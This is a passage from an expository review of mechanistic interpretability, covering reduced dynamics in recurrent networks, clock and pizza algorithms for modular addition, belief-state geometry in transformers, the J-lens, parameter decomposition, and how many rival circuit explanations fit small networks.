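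A line is also unlikely to fully describe neural activity in monkeys. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that activity first accumulates evidence linearly and later rotates.

### Telling a line from slow drift

Marraffa and colleagues' reduction has two stable end states while the signals are on, with an unstable point between them. Slow drift towards two such states can look like a line attractor. Marraffa and colleagues note that training required a constant output, which a stable end state provides.

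Suppose any displacement from the unstable point grows by a factor g at each step. After T steps, the effect of a pulse that arrived at step t is g^(T−t) times its original size. On a perfect line g is 1, so all pulses count equally. If g is above 1, early pulses count more. This approximation holds until the state gets close to an end state, where late pulses have little effect.

For example, suppose each pulse has a mean of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 1. A network that adds pulses on a perfect line makes the wrong choice on 16% of trials with 100 pulses and 2% with 400. If displacements grow by 5% per step, the network is wrong on about 26% of trials with either number of pulses, because the early pulses have already determined the choice.

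| Test | Line of stable states | Drift towards two end states |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the inputs constant and start from many positions | Same speed everywhere on the line, and zero without evidence | Speed depends on position and changes direction at the unstable point |
| Add one pulse early or late | Same effect on the final position | Larger effect when early |
| Lengthen the trials | Accuracy keeps improving | Accuracy levels off |
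| Compare final states across trials | Spread out in line with total evidence | Two clusters |

A leaky memory, with g below 1, also makes accuracy level off, but then late pulses count more than early ones. In short trials, the difference between early and late pulses may be too small to detect. If displacements grow by 1% per step, for example, the first of ten pulses counts only about 9% more than the last.

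Drift toward fixed points can reduce a network's total error when there is noise. Pollock and Jazayeri ran noisy ring networks of 300 units for 15 seconds and compared the final angles with the starting ones. A ring built with two fixed points had an average bias of 0.91, because the states collected near those points, while a continuous ring had a bias of only 0.14. But noise moved states more freely around the continuous ring, so its total error was 0.80, compared with 0.55 for a ring with six fixed points. A network trained with noise may therefore do better with a few stable states than with a perfect line or ring.

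### Adding numbers by turning them into angles

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock face, that number is 12, so 7 + 8 is 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The angles add to 450 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it learned to add the rest. The method works in three steps.

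1. The embedding, which turns each input into a list of numbers, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values to produce cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). This relies on identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
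3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998, so a small error could change which answer scores highest. The network uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at others.

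Each of the five frequencies needs a sine and a cosine, so ten variables carry the sum from the MLP's 512 units to the output. Nanda and colleagues tested these variables by changing or removing parts of the computation. The intact network's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activity of 433 MLP units with formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
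| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activity | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7, so removing the ten directions leaves the network worse than guessing. Removing all the other directions improves it, which suggests that they mostly add noise. Replacing the 433 units is especially good evidence because the formulas use only a and b, yet the network's accuracy did not change.

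The explanation also predicts the effect of removing one frequency. With equal weights, removing frequency 52 cuts the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer from about 2.4 to 0.8. In the actual network, removing any one of the key frequencies considerably increased the loss.

It also helps explain how the network comes to generalise. The network memorised its training pairs early but did badly on other pairs until around 10,000 passes through the training data, when it suddenly improved. This delay is known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the scores, and found that it began to fall well before performance on new pairs improved. Performance on the training pairs also came to depend on those frequencies. The network therefore built the general method gradually while it still relied partly on memorisation, and the sudden improvement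 came as training removed the memorised solution.

This gradual process can happen without a new component switching on. In the small transformers that *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) examines, attention already plays a leading role during memorisation, and grokking recodes an existing distributed circuit.

The method doesn't explain why the network uses these five frequencies rather than others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler two-layer network and proves that frequencies compete within each unit during training. Which frequency wins depends on the random starting weights. It tends to be one that starts out strong, with its input and output phases already nearly aligned.

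### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call Nanda and colleagues' method the clock. They found that a network can represent numbers on the same kind of circle but add them in a different way, which they call the pizza.

The clock method needs to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which attention can do. The pizza method starts by averaging the two points on the circle. On a clock face, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and so do 4 and 11. The midpoint of the first pair lies at 225 degrees, near the rim, and the midpoint of the second lies at 45 degrees, much closer to the centre. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of the centre. Doubling either angle and removing full turns gives 90 degrees, the position of 3, so the network can find the answer from the line that the midpoint is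 on.

The network can double the angle t using the approximation

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

An absolute value needs only two ReLU units, one for x and one for −x, so an MLP can use this method without multiplying its inputs.

The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre of the clock face, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. More generally, the scores are

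Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so the pizza method is least reliable when a and b are nearly opposite.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on two transformers that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which does not depend on the input. When they reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With only its strongest circle, this network got 32.8% of answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got every answer right with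 three circles.

These errors after damage are strong evidence for the pizza method, since two intact networks that both answer every question correctly can't be told apart by their answers.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks tended to switch from the pizza method to the clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. They caution that many networks used neither method. Only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers met their criterion for circular embeddings, and at most 12% of deeper ones did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

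### Are they really different algorithms?

More recent work disputes how different the two methods are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at what each MLP unit receives before it applies its nonlinear function. They modelled this input as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are phases that may differ between units. If the two phases are equal within each unit, all the units with the same frequency depend on only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza method, and together they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the units depend on four quantities and the states lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In neither case do they form the circle that the clock method requires.

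Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in networks with either kind of attention, including a supposed clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. Two principal components captured more than 99% of the variance in a group of units with the same frequency. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two types of attention produced nearly the same distribution of phases. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

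This is good evidence that the networks start the computation in the same way, but weaker evidence that they complete it in the same way, because later steps can use the same disc differently. On a measure where 0 means the difference between a and b completely determines the score of the correct answer, Zhong and colleagues' pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85, a gap that a shared disc doesn't explain by itself.

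*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats clocks and pizzas as versions of a single, more general algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the candidate common to all the groups.

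The candidates need not share an exact remainder, so the method also works for a prime such as 113. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If each frequency adds at most 1 to an answer's score, their formula implies that for 113, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the correct answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other answer. Several types of network followed the predicted logarithmic growth.

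The general algorithm covers more networks than the clock or the pizza alone, but it predicts less about each network. For instance, the pizza formula predicts which pairs a network will get wrong if only one circle remains, and the general algorithm does not. The general algorithm is therefore more useful for understanding what trained networks have in common, while the specific descriptions are more useful for predicting how a particular network will fail.

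He and colleagues give a more detailed account of how individual units combine in a two-layer network. Each unit responds to one frequency, and the phase of its output weights is twice the phase of its input weights. To see why this helps, suppose a unit squares its input, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and contributes to the score of c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). Averaged over units with evenly spread phases, the score is

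½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

The phases have cancelled out, which He and colleagues describe as a majority vote that removes noise. The first term raises the score of the correct answer, and the other two raise the scores of 2a and 2b. When the network adds all frequencies, the correct answer scores highest, followed by those two. For 7 + 8 modulo 23, the answer is 15 and the runners-up are 14 and 16. He and colleagues call the combined score a "flawed indicator function". They prove this for units that square their inputs, but their main experiments use units that set negative inputs to zero.

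Rotation can also explain tasks where it is less obvious. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Its embedding seems to use many frequencies when the numbers are in their usual order, but only a few when they are arranged as powers of a suitable number. In that arrangement, multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. The same activity can seem complicated or simple depending on how the analyst maps it to the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images.

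### Two ways to remember when to respond

Two networks with only two reduced variables each can also solve the same task through different dynamics. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained rank-two recurrent networks to output zero during a delay and one afterward. Because the networks have rank two, they reduce exactly to two variables, whose flow can be plotted on a plane.

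Some networks used a region of slow points. The state crept through the region during the delay and then sped up, which triggered the response. A simple model of this is

dx/dt = x² + r

where r is a small positive number. The state moves slowest near x = 0, and its passage takes about π/√r, so doubling the delay requires making r four times smaller.

Other networks used a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state goes around repeatedly, even though nothing in the task is periodic. The output is 0 on one part of the loop and 1 on the rest, so the state's speed around the loop sets the delay.

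The two mechanisms produce equivalent outputs and similar sequences of active units during a trial, but they behave differently once it is over. A network with slow points settles into a steady state, while a network with a limit cycle repeats the response. The reduced dynamics thus predict how each network behaves beyond the period it was trained on, which we can't tell from its performance on the task.

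The two mechanisms should also react differently to a disturbance. Pushing the state forward along a limit cycle makes the next response early and shifts all later ones by the same amount. Pushing it past the slow region also makes the response early, but the network still ends in the same steady state, so the shift doesn't last.

Kurtkaya and colleagues found that the mechanism a network learns depends on how it is trained. Large learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, favoured limit cycles, while small ones allowed slow points. In simple models of the two mechanisms, doubling the delay reduces the largest workable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points, but only 4 to 8 for limit cycles. One network first learned to use slow points and later switched to a limit cycle, so a mechanism found partway through training may not be the final one.

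Small changes to the task also affected which mechanism the networks learned. When Kurtkaya and colleagues required the output to return to zero for 30 milliseconds after the response, most of the rank-two networks learned limit cycles. They saw similar patterns in more than 35,000 networks without a rank limit, trained to remember one of two cues. Longer delays favoured limit cycles, and networks that had to return to zero after responding did not develop slow points. A researcher using a trained network to model an animal's memory could therefore reach a different conclusion about the mechanism depending on how the trial ends.

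## Components that have no clear meaning

In clock-face addition and context-dependent integration, researchers could match the main reduced variables to something in the task. In many other networks, some variables match nothing in the task. We then have to decide whether, and on what grounds, we can say that such a component stands for something or plays a role we can name. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because a set of variables can evolve on its own even when no single variable in it has a meaning by itself.

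### Autonomy does not fix the axes

If the variables z evolve on their own, so do the mixtures y = Az, for any invertible matrix A. When z′ = Lz,

y′ = (ALA⁻¹)y

and only y appears on the right. A nonlinear rule z′ = g(z, u) becomes y′ = A g(A⁻¹y, u). Autonomy can therefore single out a subspace, but it cannot choose axes within it.

Suppose a network does context-dependent integration with two reduced variables. One is the evidence so far, e. The other is the context, c, which is 1 when motion is relevant and −1 when colour is:

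e′ = e + ½(1 + c) × motion + ½(1 − c) × colour

c′ = c

Now rotate the axes, so that p = 0.6e + 0.8c and q = −0.8e + 0.6c.

| | e | c | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the input | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| After motion of 0.5 and colour of −1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.3 | −1.4 |

The model can also be written as a direct update of p and q. The context, 0.8p + 0.6q, determines which signal is relevant, and the update adds 0.6 times that signal to p and subtracts 0.8 times it from q. The decision depends on 0.6p − 0.8q, which equals e, or 2.5 here. Every prediction is the same as with e and c, but p and q each respond to both evidence and context. Principal component analysis could easily return p and q instead of e and c.

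Choosing the axes with the simplest rules does not always give a unique answer. The rule c′ = c is simpler than the rule for p, but the variable w = e + 3c grows by the same amount as e at every step, so we cannot use the dynamics to distinguish evidence from evidence plus three times the context. In a linear network whose eigenvalues are real and all different, the axes are fixed because each eigenvector gives a variable that evolves without the others. But if two variables decay at the same rate, any mixture of them can also decay at that rate, and if two variables rotate into each other, no single combination of them evolves alone.

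### Four reasons why a component is hard to name

Arbitrary axes are only one explanation for a component with no clear meaning, and each explanation calls for a different response.

| Reason | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary axes | p and q above | Other axes in the same subspace have clear meanings |
| No matching task variable | The weak modes that correct location errors in Hawes and Nolan's network | Removing the component does harm, but no quantity in the task description predicts its value |
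| Shared directions | Twenty features in five dimensions | The direction responds to several unrelated things that rarely occur together |
| Curvature | A ring, which needs two dimensions for one angle | One quantity determines all the coordinates |

Features share directions when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and then reconstruct them. The features were split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. The network placed each group in its own five-dimensional subspace, at right angles to the other, and left only about 6% of the variance unexplained. Changing the axes would not make these dimensions easier to name, because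 five axes cannot match 20 features one to one.

When a model represents a single quantity along a curve, the extra dimensions have no separate meanings. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku takes up six dimensions, but it is still one number. One can check this in a new case by holding the quantity fixed and measuring how much the activity in the subspace still varies. If it barely varies, the extra dimensions come from the shape of the curve.

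A finding that no task variable matches a component is always provisional, because it depends on which variables someone tried. Continuing to search until every direction has a name assumes that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into single directions that each have a specific function. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* identifies this assumption, and the definition of autonomy does not support it.

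### Choosing axes by weights or interventions

The rest of the network can give us a reason to prefer one set of axes over another. In the evidence example, the output weights read out 0.6p − 0.8q, so that combination has a special role whichever axes we choose for the plane. The context cue also pushes activity in a particular direction.

Interventions can also help us choose coordinates. Suppose e = 2 and c = 1, so w = 5. If we describe the state by w and c and switch c to −1 while holding w fixed, the evidence jumps from 2 to 8, because e = w − 3c. If we describe it by e and c instead, the same switch changes which signal counts but leaves the stored evidence at 2. So e and c are the better choice for controlling the two quantities separately. Distributed alignment search automates this choice, but it needs a high-level model whose variables are already specified.

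The axes chosen this way depend on which parts of the network we consider. If one attention head reads e and another reads e + 3c, the two heads give different axes. We can name both, as long as we don't count them as two independent quantities in addition to c.

### Learning a partition into subspaces

Huang and Hahn look for meaningful subspaces without first guessing what they contain. They assume that features come in groups like those in their small network. For instance, only one word can be the previous word at a time, but that word may vary independently of the topic. A network could then represent each group in its own subspace, with features overlapping only with others in the same group.

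Suppose three features lie along arrows in a horizontal plane and two more lie along the vertical axis. Each state combines one feature from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the states fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Projected onto a vertical plane that mixes the groups, they spread out and their neighbours are farther away. Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimization, uses this difference:

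1. Rotate the activity and divide its coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. Within each block, find the distance from every state to its nearest neighbour.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance.
4. Merge two blocks if the activity in one still carries much information about the activity in the other, then continue.

This recovered the two groups in the small network almost perfectly. To test GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used tasks whose mechanisms other researchers had already worked out. They changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous token, and swapped the contents of one subspace at a time. If that information has its own subspace, swapping that subspace should account for most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one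 subspace has nearly all of the effect. They also divided the effects by each subspace's size or variance, since a larger subspace might have a larger effect for that reason alone.

| How they divided the activity | Average of the raw scores | Average of raw and adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimization | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.56 |
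| Principal components, better of two arrangements | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.21 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Grouping its directions did about as well as the new method on the raw scores, and better on two of the five tests, so most of the new method's advantage comes from the adjustment for size and variance. Huang and Hahn also chose their best settings using these tests, so the 0.71 may be slightly too high.

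Some subspaces do seem to have a clear meaning. At one layer of GPT-2, separate subspaces consistently held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Huang and Hahn also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that falsely stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked for his field. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". A 256-dimensional subspace affected recall but not copying, and a 64-dimensional one mainly affected copying.

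Some of the small subspaces had no clear interpretation. Huang and Hahn suggest that the rotation may need more training, that meaningful subspaces may not be at right angles to each other, or that some of the model's internal variables may be hard to describe in terms of its inputs. They also started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so a variable with only a few possible values could share a block with something else.

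The axes within each block remain arbitrary, but this does not matter if the whole block is one component. Huang and Hahn compare their groups to multidimensional features that do not split into independent parts, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). For example, if a model places the days of the week around a circle, with Monday at the far right, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate. Neither coordinate has a clear meaning alone, but together they identify the day, so the plane is the smallest meaningful component. Evidence and context, however, can vary independently, so treating them as one component would lose a useful distinction.

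### Taking the meaning from a theory of the task

If we know how the training data was generated, we can sometimes calculate what an ideal predictor would need to track. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. It outputs 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and after each output it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who initially considers both states equally likely should assign A a probability of 74% after one 1 and 84% after two. This probability, the observer's belief state, contains everything in the past outputs that helps predict future ones.

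Belief states are autonomous by construction, because the next belief depends only on the current belief and the next token. Their meaning is also clear because each coordinate is the probability of a hidden state. The probabilities add up to one, so with three hidden states every belief is a point in a triangle. For some machines, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a two-dimensional projection of a trained transformer's final residual stream closely matched the predicted fractal.

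That is a much more specific prediction than a correlation with one variable. It still doesn't establish how the transformer obtains the belief. An observer can update a belief token by token, but a transformer can recompute it from the whole text at every position.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked how a transformer represents several hidden processes at once. They combined the outputs of five processes into single tokens, so the data did not explicitly label the separate processes. Each process had a three-dimensional hidden state. An observer could track a belief over every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or a separate belief for each process, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. The separate beliefs lose no information if the processes are independent given the tokens.

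During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance fell to about 10. Tracking all the combinations would have required 135 by the same measure. Shai and colleagues got similar results with a larger network whose residual stream had 480 dimensions, so a lack of space does not explain why the networks use so few.

They then made the processes depend on one another in a way that separate beliefs could not capture. The networks still learned separate beliefs first, although this made them less accurate, and only gradually used more dimensions. The added dimensions presumably represent correlations between processes, which could explain why some dimensions are necessary but don't correspond to any single part of the task.

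In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test whether a transformer relies on such beliefs. They build on the 2024 result and on 2025 work by Piotrowski and colleagues, who also found belief states in transformers. The data for the 2026 paper came from two simulated agents that reacted to each other's actions. Tracking the agents separately again requires fewer dimensions than tracking them jointly. If each agent has three hidden states and the second can take three actions, it requires 10 dimensions instead of 26.

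The trained transformer represented the belief about each agent in a separate subspace, with an R² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those of an ideal observer holding the new combination of beliefs. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between an edit with no effect and a perfect edit. This is good evidence that the network uses the two beliefs separately, though the method did not work well for every process they tried.

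The theory still leaves some freedom in the choice of axes. Shai and colleagues calculate the probability of a sequence by multiplying a starting vector by one matrix for each token. Inserting an invertible matrix A and its inverse between neighbouring matrices doesn't change any of these probabilities, so the coordinates have a definite meaning only after we choose a particular machine as the source of the data. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in feedback. Finding a subspace for each agent therefore does not show that the data came from two agents, although the data in their experiments did.

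Another limit is that calculating what an ideal learner would track does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences left out of training, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out. The problem is even more basic for ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden process that generated it.

### Choosing directions that the model can put into words

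A language model's own vocabulary is another source of names. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given layer, the researchers measured how a small change in a token's residual stream affects the final layer at that token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Combining this average with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, pushing activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", immediately or later.

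The J-space consists of all the states that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with non-negative weights. It isn't a subspace in the usual sense. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions together may span the entire residual stream. The J-space is limited because each state in it combines only a few of them. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activity.

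That small part can have a large effect. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered 6. They also built a representation of such unspoken concepts without the J-lens, split it into a part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped each part in 90 similar prompts.

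| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically held only 10% to 15% of the representation's variance but had most of the effect. The last two rows also show that most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. The remainder must therefore normally influence those coordinates. This is leakage from the complement, so the J-space does not evolve on its own, even though it strongly controls these answers.

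The J-lens also misses some variables that the model uses. The researchers returned to line-breaking and gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with lines of fixed width. When the model continued the text, it broke lines at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same change shifted one answer from 46 to 65. Keeping only the directions with verbal names would therefore have missed the count that controls line-breaking.

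A name in the J-lens can also be irrelevant to the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, but when it had to continue the text, it still wrote in Spanish.

These names work best for concepts that fit into one token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and the list of active words doesn't show how they are related. The researchers also found some positions and layers where the leading words made no sense to them.

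### Structure in the data or in the network

Most methods for dividing up a network's activity look for patterns in recordings of it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that these patterns may come from the data rather than the network's computation. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes them separately. Its activity will still trace out the curve, and an analyst might mistake the curve for part of the network's computation.

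The same problem affects reduced variables. In the two-unit network, the first unit seemed to evolve alone only because the second stayed in a fixed proportion to it. Two inputs that always vary together in the data can mislead an analyst in the same way. Changing one input on its own would reveal the mistake, but testing on new data in which the two still vary together would not.

The essay's other examples concern how a method divides the activity. Suppose a model represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use as few active directions as possible. If it has one direction for each of the four combinations, only one is active at a time, whereas separate directions for colours and shapes require two. Training therefore favours a "red square" direction over the separate "red" and "square"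 directions that the later layers read.

Computation can also leave by-products. A layer might approximate x² with a weighted sum of ten hidden units, each of which responds to x differently. Later layers use only that sum, which is one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations. The other nine directions don't affect the output, but they vary with x and can look meaningful. An analyst who didn't look at the output weights would have little reason to single out the direction that matters.

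In the comments on the essay, several readers accept the examples but reject the pessimism. One reply is that interventions can expose a feature that belongs only to the data, since changing it should not affect the output. Another is that it is useful to learn that a model represents red squares even if the model treats colour and shape separately, because one can still add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to find the effect of red.

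One of the essay's writers replies that a list of individual unit activations also contains all the information, without any error. The difficulty is finding which combinations the model uses, and if that requires looking at later computations, then studying one layer's activity alone is not enough. The writer agrees that the essay has no conclusive argument. Its examples are a convincing case against drawing conclusions from activity alone, but a much weaker one against reduced variables that have passed intervention and leakage tests.

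The objection does count against treating Huang and Hahn's partition as final. Their method finds subspaces whose contents are nearly independent in the recorded data, so it would probably merge two quantities that always vary together there, even if the network processes them separately. Their interventions are therefore more important evidence than the low neighbour distances.

### Decomposing the weights instead

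The essay suggests using the weights, since they contain the computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) put all of a network's weights into one long vector and split it into components that add up to the original vector. In their example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Deleting the component that holds this fact should change the output when the network needs the fact, and otherwise have no effect.

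Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components to meet three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: only a few components are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes, keeps those that contribute most, and trains them to match the full network.
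- Simplicity: each active component uses matrices of low rank in as few layers as possible.

Faithfulness and simplicity alone would leave the axes free again. The recurrent weights of a rank-two network are a sum of two rank-one pieces:

W = m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ

But the same weights also equal

W = ½(m₁ + m₂)(n₁ + n₂)ᵀ + ½(m₁ − m₂)(n₁ − n₂)ᵀ

Both versions are exact and consist of two rank-one pieces, but we can use minimality to choose between them. If the activity on some inputs overlaps with n₁ but not with n₂, the first version needs only one piece on those inputs, while the second needs both. This criterion defines the components by when the network uses them as well as by the weights.

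In their 2025 paper, Braun and colleagues tested the method only on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One stored features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had hidden units, and a third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors. Its success on the third model is an advantage over dividing the activity layer by layer, which can break up a mechanism that spans layers. Braun and colleagues list the amount of computation the method needs and its sensitivity to training settings as problems to solve before it can handle larger models.

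The method also relies on data, since minimality depends on the training inputs. If two mechanisms are always active together on those inputs, minimality gives no reason to separate them. We also can't learn what a component means from the weights alone. One reader of the Apollo essay points out that we could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe unless we know what A and B are. Decomposing the weights can improve the division into components, but we still have to examine the inputs to name them.

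### Leaving a component unnamed

Sometimes the best description of a component is its dynamical role. In the line model of evidence accumulation, the displacement q doesn't correspond to anything in the task, but we can say what pushes it away from zero, how fast it decays and how it changes the stored total as it decays. Hawes and Nolan's weak modes also have a clear role in correcting errors. The 15 operative dimensions that Krause and colleagues found for context-dependent integration could be described the same way, even if most of them are never named in terms of the task.

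Such a description should rely on properties that do not depend on the choice of axes. The matrices L and ALA⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, so changing the axes does not change the rates of growth, decay and rotation. The number of fixed points, their stability and the output's response to each input also stay the same. The size of a single coordinate or the angle between two axes can change.

A role is also easier to test than a loosely chosen name. If a component correlates with how certain the correct answer is, calling it "confidence" suggests that it should affect many decisions the way confidence would. It is a narrower claim to say that the component decays over about ten steps and cancels errors in the position estimate. Researchers can test this by disturbing the component and timing its decay, then removing it and measuring the errors that remain. An account with unnamed components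 can make correct predictions whether or not it counts as a mechanistic explanation.

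## When several reductions fit the same network

Changing the axes changes how we describe a reduction but not its predictions. The problem is more serious when two reductions both pass the tests but make different claims about what a network computes or which units do the computing.

XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it by finding "A or B" and "A and B", then checking that the first is true and the second false. It could also find "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true. No change of axes turns one method into the other, because the second method's variables are both 0 whenever A equals B, while the first method's are both 0 if A and B are 0 and both 1 if A and B are 1.

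### Counting the rivals in very small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted incompatible explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if both use the same kind of simplification to explain the same behaviour, but they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

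Their first example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in the two directions researchers use.

- From circuit to algorithm: find every circuit (a subset of the units and connections) that gives the right answers when run by itself. Then use thresholds to turn each unit's activation into 0 or 1, and look for logic gates that fit. An interpretation is valid if each gate, applied to the values of the units that feed it, always gives the value read off its own unit.
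- From algorithm to circuit: write down a formula for XOR and try to assign its intermediate steps to groups of units. An assignment is valid if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

The first search found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the second search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas, and both passed, with 159 valid assignments between them.

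As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

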